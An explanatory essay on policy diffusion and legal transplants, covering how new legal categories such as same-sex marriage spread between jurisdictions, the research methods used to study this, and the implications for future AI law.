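# Which jurisdictions create new legal categories first, how those categories spread, and what this implies for AI law

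## What is a new legal category, and how do laws spread?

A legal category is a status, right or class of thing that the law attaches consequences to. Examples include "spouse", "legal person" and, in the European Union's legislation on artificial intelligence, "high-risk AI system". Most legislation uses existing categories, but legislatures occasionally add one, as the Netherlands did when it opened marriage to same-sex couples and New Zealand did when it made a river a legal person. Other jurisdictions sometimes adopt the same category later. Political scientists study this as policy diffusion, in which one jurisdiction's adoption of a policy changes the chance that another adopts it. Comparative lawyers study the same events as transplants or receptions of law. Both bodies of research are relevant to AI because governments are now deciding what new categories they need for it.

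A new legal category differs from a new rule. A parliament that wants a cleaner river can raise the fine for dumping waste, which makes pollution more expensive but leaves everyone's legal position unchanged. Or it can give the river legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. The river can then own property and sue the polluter, and courts face new questions, such as who speaks for it. *Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi, 2012), a survey of research on how policies cross borders, describes the political scientist Peter Hall's scale of policy change. First-order change alters the setting of an existing policy, second-order change introduces a new instrument, and third-order change alters the framework of ideas that defines the problem. The higher fine is a first-order change. Legal personality for a river is at least a second-order change, and arguably a third-order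 one if it changes what lawmakers think a river is.

A first mover is the first jurisdiction to put a legal category into binding law. A follower is any jurisdiction that enacts it afterwards, and a proposer is one that only debated or proposed it. These labels record dates, so they don't show whether the first mover influenced anyone. Two countries may pass the same law a year apart because the second watched the first, or because both faced the same scandal or technology and would have acted anyway. Gilardi recounts that the statistician Francis Galton raised this problem in 1889, when he objected that some of the peoples whose marriage laws were compared in a paper might have taken their customs from a common source.

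Researchers sometimes find direct proof that one country's law influenced another's. Venezuela's tax haven legislation referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature, and Venezuela blacklisted itself because its drafters had copied a Mexican blacklist that included it. Usually, though, researchers have to infer influence from patterns. They may trace a decision through documents and interviews, or test whether the policies of rivals, neighbours or countries with the same religion predict a country's own after controlling for domestic conditions. Even then, a shock that affects all these countries can be mistaken for influence.

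### Four mechanisms

Gilardi groups the many proposed explanations of how laws spread into four types: learning, competition, emulation and coercion. They lead to different predictions about which jurisdictions follow and how soon.

Learning means that a government adopts a policy because of evidence of how it worked elsewhere. In the strict version, officials start with a belief about the policy's effects and revise it as results come in from other places. They revise it more when the results are consistent and when their original belief was weak. If governments learn this way, those that follow should have the same problem and be able to interpret the evidence, and they should adopt the policy slowly, because results take months or years to appear. Craig Volden found this pattern in US children's health insurance, where states tended to copy programmes from states where the share of poor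 children without insurance had fallen. Officials are often less careful, and a striking example can lead them to copy a policy well before good evidence exists. After Chile privatised its pensions in 1981, other Latin American governments admired the rise in savings that followed, but most of that rise turned out to have other causes.

Under competition, a government adopts a policy to win, or avoid losing, business, people or revenue. The first mover's rivals are likely to follow, wherever they are. Gilardi gives an example from research on treaties that protect foreign investors. A country that sells coffee to Europe is more likely to sign one if other countries selling coffee to Europe have signed, while signatures by countries that sell steel to North America make no such difference. Rivals should quickly match a law that attracts business, but each will wait for the others before adopting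 one that drives business away. In both cases, the competitive pressure lasts as long as the rival's law remains in force.

Emulation occurs when a government copies a policy because respected or similar governments have it, regardless of the policy's results. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) expect a government that copies a particular leader to do so almost at once or lose interest. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, whose work on international norms Gilardi summarises, instead expect a slow start while campaigners win over states one by one, then a rush once about a third of the potential adopters have joined. By then, the governments that hold out are the ones that have to justify their position. Women's suffrage, which changed who counted as a voter and so comes close to a new legal category, looks more like the second pattern. Domestic conditions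 were crucial until the 1930s, and international influence mattered more later.

Coercion means that a more powerful body pushes others to adopt a law through legal requirements, money or access to a market. Jurisdictions that depend on that body follow, at a pace set by its deadlines and rewards. The EU required candidate countries to adopt its legislation before they could join, which worked well up to the 2004 enlargement but less well afterwards in countries such as Serbia and Turkey, where complying was politically harder. The World Bank had less success with pension reform in Latin America, where even governments that needed its money departed from its advice. Gilardi would prefer to leave coercion out of the definition of diffusion, because it involves an authority pressing those below it rather than equals influencing each other, but he includes it because much of the field does.

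### A test on antismoking laws

All four mechanisms usually make a jurisdiction more likely to adopt a policy once a neighbour has, so a neighbour effect alone doesn't show which mechanism is responsible. Shipan and Volden tried to separate the mechanisms using local antismoking laws. They took the 675 US cities with at least 50,000 inhabitants in 2000 and recorded when, between 1975 and 2000, each first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to tobacco. They used event history analysis, which estimates the chance each year that a jurisdiction that has not yet adopted a policy will do so. The average chance was about 1.5% a year. The model controlled for city size, income, education and form of government, as well as smoking rates, tobacco growing and lobbying in the state.

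Shipan and Volden used a different measure for each mechanism, and the table gives the results when they tested the mechanisms one at a time. The table uses "emulation" for what they call "imitation".

| Mechanism | Measure | Effect on a city's odds of adopting |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population already living under local restrictions | 49% higher for each extra ten percentage points |
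| Competition | Population of cities within ten miles that lack the law, relative to the city's own population | 33% lower for a rise of one standard deviation |
| Emulation | Whether the nearest bigger city has the law | About three times as high |
| Coercion | Whether the state has a law of its own; whether state law bars or limits local ones | 26% lower; 94% lower |

All four effects remained when they were estimated together in a single model. The emulation estimate shrank the most, to less than half its earlier size, mainly because part of what had looked like copying the big neighbour was learning from cities across the state, including that neighbour. The learning estimate fell by about a fifth and the competition estimate by a quarter, while the coercion estimate stayed about the same.

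Coercion in this study mostly stopped cities from acting. Its strongest form was preemption, in which a higher government's law displaces a lower one's. The tobacco industry sought preemption from state legislatures to get around strict cities. North Carolina shows how much local lawmaking such a statute can hold back. Its preemption law left three months in which localities could still act, and they passed 89 new regulations in that time, compared with 16 in all the years before.

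To test the timing of these effects, Shipan and Volden replaced each measure with its value two years earlier. The emulation coefficient fell by nearly half, from 0.456 to 0.243, and was barely distinguishable from zero. The learning and competition coefficients each fell by less than a quarter. This is consistent with officials copying a leader promptly or not at all, while evidence and commercial pressure continue to influence them. The size of the drop in emulation is uncertain, though, because the two estimates have standard errors of about 0.16 and 0.18.

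City size also mattered. A city of 50,000 people had 59% greater odds of adopting the law if its nearest bigger neighbour had it, compared with 34% for a city of 500,000. The effect disappeared at about 1.2 million people. Larger cities also responded more to experience elsewhere in the state and worried less about losing customers. State preemption held back both large and small cities.

The weak point is the measure of learning, which captures officials' opportunity to learn, not whether they studied results. Gilardi notes that researchers have used much the same measure, the share of earlier adopters, for learning in one study, competition in another and the strength of a norm in a third. Shipan and Volden argue that widespread adoption was a fair sign of success because cities seldom repealed these laws and health research found them effective. A new legal category may have no such evidence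 behind it for years. The finding that emulation fades fast also may not apply to a change in who counts as a spouse or a person, because antismoking ordinances are new rules for familiar kinds of place, and those studied were all in one country.

### Legal transplants

Diffusion research counts adoptions, which assumes that two jurisdictions with the same statute have adopted the same thing. Comparative lawyers have argued about that assumption for fifty years. In *Legal Transplants*, the legal historian Watson (1974) denied that a society's laws usually grow out of its own circumstances. Watson wrote in a later passage, quoted by the legal scholar Peukert, that borrowing has at most times been "the principal way in which the law has developed". One of Watson's examples is a set of rules on property between spouses, which passed from the Visigoths to the rest of the Iberian peninsula, from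 Spain to California, and from California to other western states. Watson reasoned that if rules can outlast the societies that made them and spread beyond them, the tie between law and society must be loose.

The comparative lawyer Pierre Legrand published the best-known reply in 1997. In that essay (translated into Portuguese as *A Impossibilidade de “Transplantes Jurídicos”*), Legrand argues that a rule consists of words together with the meaning that a community of lawyers gives them. That meaning depends on their education, language and traditions, which another country does not acquire by copying the words. The borrower ends up with a different rule in the same wording. Legrand's example is *O'Reilly v Mackman*, a 1982 decision in which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, required claimants in public-law cases to use a special procedure instead of an ordinary lawsuit.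 The distinction between public and private law had become important in France alongside inquisitorial courts and judges with expertise in administration. England had neither, and the decision led to wide uncertainty about which cases counted as public and what role judges should play in them.

The French civil code of 1804 allows a closer comparison, because its wording changed little when other countries adopted it. *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions* (Graziadei, 2006) records that the Dutch code of 1838 and the Italian code of 1865 were largely translations of it. French courts built a general system of strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, on Article 1384, which covers damage caused by things in a person's custody. Dutch and Italian law did not develop that way. Foreign lawyers often followed the code's wording more closely than the French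 did.

A law can spread by several mechanisms in turn. Napoleon's armies imposed the Napoleonic Code on much of Europe, but it generally stayed in force after his defeat. Graziadei attributes this partly to the code's content, much of which rested on a shared legal heritage, and partly to its loose drafting, which left room for local habits.

Watson and Legrand disagree less than their slogans suggest. Watson is right that legislatures constantly copy one another's texts. Legrand calls transplants impossible because he treats any change of meaning as a change of rule, and he concedes that one of his essay's main illustrations, on Roman, French and Prussian sales law, goes beyond the empirical evidence. His argument still supports a practical warning that a copied statute may do more, less or something else in a country with different courts, procedures and related rules. For example, two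 countries could both declare a river a legal person but differ entirely in who may sue on its behalf and with what money.

### The Brussels effect

A rule can also affect other countries without their legislatures copying it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this process and set out the theory behind it in Bradford (2012), *The Brussels Effect*. The de facto Brussels effect occurs when firms that must obey EU rules to sell in Europe follow the same rules worldwide. The de jure effect occurs when other legislatures copy the rules. The first can lead to the second when exporters that have already paid to comply lobby their own governments to impose the same costs on competitors at home. Legislatures also copy EU rules for other reasons. In a later interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, adds that the rules are detailed, exist in many languages and come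 with offers of technical help, which makes them convenient templates for countries with fewer specialists.

Only the de jure effect is policy diffusion as defined above, and it can work through any of the four mechanisms. The de facto effect can occur without it. Bradford (2014) points out in *Exporting Standards* that American law on privacy, food safety and competition stayed different from European law while much of global business followed European rules. Bradford places the process between cooperation and coercion, since firms would often prefer another rule but would lose more by giving up the European market.

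Five conditions must hold. The first is market size, measured for each industry by how much it sells in the regulating market compared with elsewhere. EU rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars changed what Japanese and Korean manufacturers did but had little effect on American ones, which sold almost no cars in Europe. The second is regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write rules and the power to punish firms that break them. A big economy can lack this capacity, as the EU does in fields such as corporate taxation, where member states have kept control.

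The third condition is a preference for strict rules. A firm that meets the strictest standard usually meets the laxer ones as well, so the strictest large market's rules prevail. A jurisdiction does not have to regulate first to have this influence. Until the 1980s the United States set the world's norms for consumer and environmental protection, and European firms adjusted to them. Then the EU adopted tighter rules, and the influence reversed.

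Fourth, the targets of the rule must be unable to leave. Consumers stay where they are, so a company that wants to sell to them has to follow the law that protects them. Capital moves more easily, so a European tax on financial transactions could push trading to other centres. This condition also shows that the theory is limited to rules that bind sellers. It doesn't cover a legal status such as "spouse", which requires nothing of exporters.

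The last condition is that firms cannot, or do not want to, split their products or conduct by market. Bradford distinguishes several reasons. The obstacle may be legal. Companies cannot, for example, complete a global merger in one country and abandon it in another. It may be technical, as when a company cannot easily separate its European users' data from everyone else's. It may also be economic, because one production line costs less than two. Some firms could split their products but choose a single standard to protect a global brand. Where splitting is cheap and customers do not mind, a firm can follow the strict rule in Europe and the lax one elsewhere.

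## Which places adopt new laws first, and how do researchers know?

Most research on which governments act first is about the American states, because there are fifty of them under one constitution and scholars have dated hundreds of their laws to the year. The political scientist Jack Walker began this research in 1969 with a study of 88 state policies, and found that larger and richer states tend to adopt new laws earlier. He attributed this to slack resources, meaning that a state with more people, money and skilled legislative staff is better able to work out the details of an untried policy and to absorb the losses if it fails.

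*State Policy Innovativeness Revisited* (Boehmke and Skinner, 2012) describes how Walker measured how early states adopt policies. For each policy, the first state to adopt it scores one, the last scores zero, and the rest fall in between according to their dates. If the first state passed a law in 1950 and the last in 1990, a state that passed it in 1960 scores 0.75. A state's overall score is its average across all the policies. Walker counted a policy as an innovation if it was new to the state adopting it, however old it was elsewhere, so a state could score highly without ever being the first to adopt a policy.

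In 1973 the political scientist Virginia Gray questioned whether some states are generally early to adopt new laws. She compared 12 policy areas and found that the order of adoption varied widely among them. Walker's scores were also misleading for states that had not adopted a policy by the end of the study. These states scored zero, the same as the last adopter, even if they were about to pass the law. Researchers largely stopped using general scores and began explaining the adoption of one policy at a time.

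Boehmke and Skinner revived the idea by scoring states. Each year, a state has an opportunity to adopt every policy that at least one other state has adopted and it has not. Its score is the share of these opportunities it takes. Over two years, the average state had about 70 opportunities and took 3.3 of them. Across 137 policies that began spreading in 1912 or later, California scored highest, and it adopted before Mississippi on 86% of them. To check whether chance could explain such gaps, Boehmke and Skinner shuffled the adoption dates among the states 2,500 times. The largest differences in the shuffled data were half the size of the real ones. Boehmke told the broadcaster WGBH (2013) that California might take ten years to adopt a typical policy and Mississippi up to thirty, but he warned against reading much into small differences in rank.

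The rate scores supported Walker on size and wealth. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, states with more people, higher incomes and larger urban populations adopted at higher rates, as did more liberal states. Each additional million residents was associated with an adoption rate 0.126 percentage points higher, compared with a long-run average of just under 5%. States with more professional legislatures did not adopt at reliably higher rates. Rankings also changed over time. New York was a clear leader before 1959 but only slightly above the middle afterwards, while Florida and Texas each rose by at least 20 places. The scores measure only speed, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *which states are most innovative* (2012) records the objection that a state deserves no credit for rushing into a policy that turns out badly.

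### Being early and being first

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, collected 602 state laws adopted between the 1950s and 2020 and counted how often each of the 48 contiguous states passed one in the first year that any state did. Their averages imply that two to four states adopted the average law in that first year, so a state they count as an innovator is sometimes one of several.

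They found no sign that bigger or richer states innovate more. From 1950 to 1989, the average state was among the innovators 0.38 times a year. States one standard deviation more populous were among them about 0.02 times a year less often, and states one standard deviation richer about 0.02 times a year more often. Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero, and since 1990 both estimates have been slightly negative. The earlier population estimate is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval that allows the larger state an advantage of at most about 7%. For income, an advantage of about 20% would still fit the data. California introduced the most laws, but Florida and Texas ranked in the middle, and Connecticut, a much smaller state, ranked near the top.

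Urbanisation was the exception. A state one standard deviation more urban introduced about a quarter more laws than average in both periods. Boehmke and Skinner treat urbanisation as one of the slack resources, so this finding partly supports Walker's idea. Big, rich states also tend to be urban, so it is hard to tell how much each characteristic contributes.

Politics has become relevant in recent decades. DellaVigna and Kim classed each law as right-leaning, left-leaning or non-partisan. Since 1990, states with a Republican vote share one standard deviation higher have introduced 0.031 more right-leaning laws a year and 0.033 fewer left-leaning ones. The average state introduced about 0.06 of each a year, so each difference is about half the average. There was no robust pattern in earlier decades, and one-party control of the whole state government made no clear difference in either period.

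This result mixes who goes first with who follows. DellaVigna and Kim inferred a law's leaning from the voting patterns of the states that adopted it later. If Texas introduced a law with no obvious political content, and other Republican states copied it because they trust Texas, the law would count as right-leaning and Texas would appear to have introduced it for partisan reasons. The finding shows that partisan laws now tend to start in states that resemble their later adopters, but it doesn't explain why they do.

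The two studies disagree about size and wealth partly because a state can be early without being first. A state that always waits for a pioneer but then acts promptly can earn a high rate score. Massachusetts ranked tenth in Boehmke and Skinner's study, although according to WGBH it was the first to adopt about a tenth of the policies. But this can't be the whole explanation. States with higher scores in Boehmke and Skinner's study also tended to be among the first five or ten adopters more often, with correlations above 0.87. And DellaVigna and Kim found that population and income did not reliably predict the speed of later adoptions either.

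Some of the disagreement therefore probably comes from the choice of laws and statistical controls. An earlier draft with the same title (DellaVigna and Kim 2022) covered over 700 policies and found that larger and richer states were slightly more likely to innovate. An effect that appears or disappears depending on these choices is unlikely to be large. Size and wealth predict poorly where a new law will start, even if they help to explain which states adopt new laws often.

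### Event history analysis

The main tool for studying followers is event history analysis, the method that Shipan and Volden used on antismoking laws. Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry introduced it to the field in 1990 with a study of state lotteries. Earlier researchers had looked at either a state's own characteristics or the influence of its neighbours, but rarely both. Mallinson and Jansa (2025) explain how the method works in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* The data contain a row for every state in every year, beginning when the first state adopts the policy. The outcome is zero in each year a state lacks the policy and one in the year it adopts, after which the state drops out of the data. States that never adopt contribute zeros until the study ends, so researchers can use their years without the policy and don't have to guess when they might adopt it.

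A common version is the logit model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bx + cs

Here p is the chance that a state adopts the policy this year, given that it has not already done so. The odds of adoption are p / (1 − p). The policy's baseline is set by a, x stands for the state's own characteristics, such as income, and s measures how far similar states have already adopted the policy. Researchers estimate the coefficients b and c. If s rises by one, the odds are e^c times as high, where e is about 2.718.

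A hypothetical state with a 3% chance each year of adopting some law has odds of 0.03 / 0.97, or about 0.031. If adoption by like-minded states doubles those odds to 0.062, the yearly chance rises to 0.062 / 1.062, or 5.8%. Over ten years, the chance of not adopting the law falls from 74% (0.97^10) to 55%, so the chance of adopting it rises from 26% to 45%.

The example keeps the yearly chance constant, which it rarely is, but the numbers are otherwise realistic. In DellaVigna and Kim's data, the yearly chance was 3% in the early decades and 5% recently, and their largest recent effect multiplies the odds by 1.9.

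### From neighbours to parties

DellaVigna and Kim measured s on a scale from minus one to one. For geography, they checked whether more of a state's 15 nearest neighbors had adopted a law than expected by chance. If 16 states have a law and five are among the nearest 15, the measure is close to zero. If ten are, it is close to one. They built similar measures for states with similar populations and economies, states that voted similarly in presidential elections, and states with the same party in control. The measures share a scale, so their effects can be compared. The table converts the coefficients into the increase in a state's odds of adopting when the measure goes from zero to one.

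| Earlier adoption by states similar in | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population and economy | 16% | 26% | 32% | 30% | 22% |
| Location | 43% | 17% | 32% | 23% | 52% |
| Presidential vote | 11% | 7% | 27% | 58% | 62% |
| Party in control of state government | 13% | 26% | 19% | 49% | 90% |

The last row applies to states where one party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers. Among states with divided governments, adoption by other such states did not predict whether a state would adopt a law.

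DellaVigna and Kim conclude that proximity was the best predictor until 2000 and party control was the best afterwards. The evidence for the second claim is stronger. Proximity was well ahead in the 1970s, but in the 1980s its estimate was lower than those for party control and for population and economy, and in the 1990s it only tied with population and economy. The two political measures rose far too much after 2000 for the increase to be chance. They overtook proximity even though it did not become less important in absolute terms.

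To illustrate the change, DellaVigna and Kim simulated how a law that California introduced in 2000 would spread. When they used the relationships of the 1990s, the law spread mostly through the West. When they used those of the 2010s, it spread to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, while nearby Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it. Actual adoption of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, changed in a similar way. In the 1960s, states' politics did not predict when they joined the programme. When states could expand it from 2014, Republican-voting states did so later or not at all, although the federal government paid nearly the whole cost and a larger share of their residents stood to benefit.

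States under the same party might adopt the same laws because their voters want them. DellaVigna and Kim checked this in the 33 states with enough survey data by adding measures of voters' policy views and of migration between states to their model. For the years since 2000, the coefficient on similar voting fell from 0.41 to 0.29, while the coefficient on party control fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. They also examined 118 occasions since 1990 when one party won full control of a state. Over the next four years, the yearly chance of adopting a law that leaned the party's way rose by about two percentage points relative to the chance of adopting one that leaned the other way. Neutral laws were unaffected. The same test on 141 changes of control between 1950 and 1989 found no effect. This before-and-after comparison is the best evidence that party control itself causes states to adopt laws.

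Daniel Mallinson's *Who Are Your Neighbors?* (2021) covers 556 policies adopted from 1960 to 2014 and finds a different pattern. The influence of bordering states declined, while that of ideologically similar states stayed fairly stable. Much of the difference may come from the measures used. Mallinson looked at ideology and the few states that border each state, whereas DellaVigna and Kim looked at party control and the nearest third of the country. Mallinson's data also stop in 2014, so they cover only about half of the decade in which DellaVigna and Kim found party control to be strongest. Both studies found that politics became more important relative to geography, but they draw largely on the same database, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

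Mallinson also published *Growth and gaps* (2021), a meta-analysis of research on policy adoption in the American states. It covers 507 statistical models from 185 articles, selected from over 2,700 found in a search. On average, states were more likely to adopt a policy if their neighbours had, and less likely if the earlier adopters were ideologically distant. States with liberal governments were more likely to adopt policies, and those with Republican or divided governments were less likely.

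The effects behind these averages vary by kind of policy. Mallinson (2021), in *What Do We Know About How Policies Spread?*, reports that neighbours and ideologically similar states strongly influenced the adoption of morality policies, such as abortion law. Having more liberal citizens made a state more likely to adopt regulatory policies, while Republican control and divided government made it less likely. A new legal category could fall into either group, depending on whether people see it as a moral question or a technical one. Mallinson also found signs that studies showing no effect of neighbours or ideology had gone unpublished, which would make the published averages too high.

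### Copying or coincidence

Galton's objection about common sources also applies to these models, and adding more adoptions to the data does not resolve it. DellaVigna and Kim give the example of a lobbyist who works in several neighbouring states at once.

Boehmke and Skinner found that states appeared to adopt more new laws in years when bordering states were doing the same. But the effect of bordering states disappeared when they controlled for national conditions in each two-year period, such as a recession or a new federal grant. A common cause was therefore a likelier explanation for the pattern than diffusion between neighbors. Their test concerned the general pace of lawmaking, so individual laws may still have spread from one state to the next.

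One way researchers test for copying is with a dyadic model, which studies pairs of states instead of single ones. They record whether state B's policy moves towards state A's, and they exclude pairs in which neither has the policy, because B would have nothing to copy. Volden used this design to show that states moved towards the more successful children's health insurance programmes in particular. A state that adopts a policy for purely domestic reasons still moves closer to every earlier adopter, so copying is plausible only when B moves towards some of them more than others, in a way that fits a mechanism such as learning.

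Other researchers look for pairs of states in which one follows the other across many policies. The order may be accidental for a single law, but a lasting link is more likely if it recurs on dozens of unrelated laws, usually within a few years. Inferring a whole network of these links takes a great deal of data. *Collaborative Research*, a project that aimed to do this, set out to at least triple the size of the largest existing database of state policies. According to work that Mallinson and Jansa cite, California and New York tend to set off waves of adoption across the country, while Florida, Oregon, Texas and Massachusetts lead within their regions. Even a recurring order does not prove that one state influences another, because two states with similar voters and economies would repeatedly produce the same order if one had a faster legislature.

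The wording of statutes can provide more direct evidence. Software can search bills for long passages that also appear in earlier bills, and a shared paragraph is much less likely to be a coincidence than a shared date. The Venezuelan tax law that still mentioned the Mexican legislature was an extreme case. But even identical wording may come from a third source. The Uniform Law Commission drafts non-partisan model laws for the states, and the American Legislative Exchange Council supplies legislators with ready-made bills. Each offers the same text to many states, so two states that enact it may never have looked at each other's laws. Text comparison also misses ideas that a legislature borrows but puts in its own words. DellaVigna and Kim could not use this test because their data include only adoption dates.

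### Results that change as more states adopt

Researchers often study a law while it is still spreading. Mallinson and Jansa tested how much this affects the results. From the same database, they took 83 policies that began spreading in 1964 or later and had reached at least 42 states. They first analyzed only the early adoptions of each policy, then repeated the analysis as they added each later year of adoptions. For state lotteries, the first model used data through 1973, when only New Hampshire, New Jersey, Michigan, Massachusetts and Maryland had one. The next added Maine, which adopted a lottery in 1974, and the last ran through 2013, when 44 states had one.

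The estimated influence of neighbours varied widely until about 20 states had adopted a policy, then mostly stabilised, but its statistical significance remained erratic. It reached the usual 5% threshold at any stage for only 22 of the 83 policies, and for some of these it gained and lost significance as more states adopted. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes during trials, it was not significant at 30 or 40 adopters, but was significant at a point in between and again at 48. For anti-hazing laws, the influence of ideologically similar states was significant only while between 16 and 19 states had adopted. A researcher who published then would have reported an effect that later data did not support.

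In 2018 Mallinson and Lee Hannah found that medical marijuana laws spread between ideologically similar states. When they repeated the study in 2024 with more adoptions, they no longer found that pattern.

Part of the instability arises because the test models contained ten explanatory variables, far too many for five adoptions. Mallinson and Jansa also used the same ten for every policy, whereas a real study would choose variables to suit the policy. Their exercise may therefore exaggerate how unreliable a careful early study would be. But the causes of adoption also change as a law spreads, so even a well-built model of the first ten adopters describes only pioneers. Pioneers tend to have resources and wide contacts, the states after them follow regional or ideological leaders, and late adopters often give in to pressure once most others have acted.

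Mallinson and Jansa name AI as an emerging field in which researchers have already begun to model state laws. They think such studies are worthwhile if researchers present them as accounts of early adoption and update them later. They also say that the early studies they see as peer reviewers sometimes cover only 8 to 12 adoptions. If a study of an AI law at that stage finds that party control explains which states have adopted it, or that neighbouring states have no influence, the finding may be correct for those states but predict the next thirty adoptions poorly.

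### Laws that did not spread

Researchers can introduce another distortion when they choose which laws to study. They usually pick laws that many states adopted, because a law with only two adopters provides little data for a statistical model. Scholars call the result pro-innovation bias. Studies in Walker's tradition generally required at least 20 adoptions. Boehmke and Skinner lowered the minimum to ten, and DellaVigna and Kim lowered it to five for their analysis of followers. Mallinson and Jansa set it at 42 because their test required nearly complete adoption histories.

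Suppose ten states each pioneer a different law, and two of the laws spread widely while no other state adopts the remaining eight. A researcher who studies only the two that spread will find that allies and neighbours followed, and may conclude that going first attracts followers, even though nobody followed in most of the ten cases. The researcher will also miss whatever stopped the other eight. A real example of a law that didn't spread widely is the Health Care Compact, an agreement under which states would ask Congress to give them control of health policy and its funding. Only four states, all conservative, had joined by the time of a 2016 study, and joining was never politically feasible in many of the others.

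In DellaVigna and Kim's data, 57% of laws introduced between the 1950s and the 1970s and observed for at least ten years had been adopted by ten or fewer states after a decade. For laws introduced since 2000, the share was 33%, though this covers only 46 laws. Laws now reach a moderate number of states faster, but the share that reach more than 20 within ten years has not clearly changed. The data probably understate how often a pioneer's law fails to spread, because a law that only one state passed is less likely to enter a database.

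The bias matters more for judging whether being first makes others follow than for establishing who was first. Researchers can establish who was first from the dates of a single law, whether or not it spread. To judge its influence on others, they would need to compare pioneering laws that spread with similar ones that did not.

### How far the American results carry over

There is less evidence of this kind for countries. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, reviewed 114 studies of diffusion among countries, federal states and cities, and found that researchers still measured the same mechanisms inconsistently. There are good studies of particular policies, including investment treaties and women's suffrage, which Gilardi describes, as well as capital taxation and pandemic rules. But Mallinson and Jansa know of no international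 dataset comparable to the one for American states. Without one, researchers cannot test at the same scale whether rich countries go first, or whether countries that adopt one law early tend to adopt others early.

The methods used to study American states transfer easily to countries, since an event history model works as well with either. The cautions about small numbers and selective samples apply at least as strongly to countries. The estimates are harder to transfer. American states share a language, a federal government, a body of constitutional law and organisations that draft bills for all of them, so one state can easily use another's statute. Party control, the strongest recent predictor, depends on the same two parties competing in every state. The Dutch and New Zealand governments have no party in common, although governments of similar ideology may still pay more attention to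 each other.

National legal categories also tend to have few adopters for a long time. When only two or three countries have adopted a category, no statistical model can separate influence from coincidence, so researchers have to work from drafts, parliamentary debates and the testimony of the people who wrote the law.

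## Why was the Netherlands first to open marriage to same-sex couples, and who followed?

On 1 April 2001, the Netherlands became the first country to open marriage to same-sex couples. The evidence on why it happened there comes mainly from Dutch court cases, commissions and votes, which *Small Change* (Waaldijk, 2001) describes in detail. Kees Waaldijk, a Dutch legal scholar, sat on the commission that recommended the reform, so he was well informed but not neutral.

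### From partnership to marriage

In 1989 Denmark became the first country to enact registered partnership, a status for same-sex couples that resembled marriage but had a different name. Dutch same-sex couples were then going to court for the right to marry. In October 1990 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled against two women, reasoning that when a married woman gives birth, her spouse becomes the child's legal father, which another woman could not be. But the court added that there might be too little justification for denying same-sex couples some of the other legal consequences of marriage.

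Within two weeks, under pressure from a majority in parliament, the justice minister asked an advisory commission for a report. Meanwhile, more than a hundred local authorities began to register same-sex couples, although registration had no legal effect. In 1992 the commission recommended a registered partnership largely on the Danish model. The Netherlands, though first to open marriage to same-sex couples, was late to introduce registered partnership. Its version took effect in 1998, after Norway, Sweden, Greenland and Iceland had introduced theirs.

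A government that included the Christian Democrats introduced the partnership bill in 1994. Later that year a coalition of Social Democrats, Liberals and social liberals replaced that government, the first Dutch coalition in eighty years without Christian Democrats. The original bill would have let siblings, or a parent and child, register as partners. The new government changed the bill to exclude close relatives, include different-sex couples, and give partners almost all the rights and duties of spouses. The main exceptions concerned children, foreigners and pensions.

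By then the lower house had already voted, by 81 to 60 in April 1996, for a non-binding resolution to open marriage to same-sex couples. In response, the government appointed eight legal experts, known as the Kortmann Commission, who reported in October 1997. All eight supported adoption by same-sex couples, and they split five to three in favour of marriage, with Waaldijk in the majority. They dealt with the Supreme Court's objection by agreeing that a birth mother's wife would not automatically become a legal parent. She would share parental authority and have to support the child, and she could become a legal parent through adoption.

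The cabinet accepted the proposals on children but rejected marriage, mainly because other countries would not generally recognise it. But the commission's survey of government experts across Europe had suggested that partnerships would be only slightly more widely recognised. The lower house repeated its demand in April 1998. After the election in May, the same three parties renewed their coalition and promised a bill. The lower house passed it by 109 votes to 33 in September 2000, and the upper house followed in December. The law's central provision is one sentence in the civil code that allows marriage between "two persons of different sex or of the same sex".

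All but two Christian Democrats in the lower house voted against opening marriage to same-sex couples. Human Rights Watch's *gay marriages diamond anniversary* (2011), a Dutch participant's account, describes warnings that the rest of the world would shun the Netherlands. Ten years later, about 1,400 of the country's 75,000 annual marriages were same-sex.

Waaldijk attributes the Dutch lead to an unusually secular population, a tradition of accommodating minorities, and a political system without referendums, but he leaves it to social scientists to substantiate these generalisations. The political scientist Kelly Kollman argues in *Pioneering Marriage for Same-sex Couples in the Netherlands* that Dutch activists and officials wanted to enhance the country's international reputation as a pioneer in social policy and gay rights. This would help to explain why the government eventually accepted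 that other countries might not recognise the marriages, since a country that wants to be known as a pioneer has less to gain from waiting for others to act.

### Waaldijk's theory of small changes

Waaldijk claims that European countries recognise homosexuality in a standard order: they decriminalise gay sex and equalise the age of consent, then ban discrimination, and finally recognise same-sex couples and parents. Each reform makes the next one possible and also puts pressure on lawmakers to pass it. For example, once a parliament has declared discrimination wrong, it finds its own family law harder to defend.

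The other claim, which he calls the "law of small change", is that a legislature will enact a reform only if people see the change as small, or if some accompanying restriction reduces its impact and reinforces disapproval of homosexuality. In the Netherlands, registered partnership had removed most of the practical differences before parliament voted on marriage, but demand for marriage remained. In a survey for the justice ministry, 80% of same-sex partners who had registered said they would have married if they could, and 62% wanted to convert their partnership into a marriage.

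European countries have usually introduced registered partnership before opening marriage to same-sex couples. By 2019, sixteen independent European countries had opened marriage, and fourteen of them already had a national registered partnership. All eleven countries that introduced partnerships before 2005 went on to open marriage. The interval between the two laws varied greatly, as the enactment years in eight jurisdictions show.

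| Jurisdiction | Partnership law | Marriage law | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1989 | 2012 | 23 |
| Norway | 1993 | 2008 | 15 |
| Sweden | 1994 | 2009 | 15 |
| Netherlands | 1997 | 2000 | 3 |
| Belgium | 1998 | 2003 | 5 |
| France | 1999 | 2013 | 14 |
| Germany | 2001 | 2017 | 16 |
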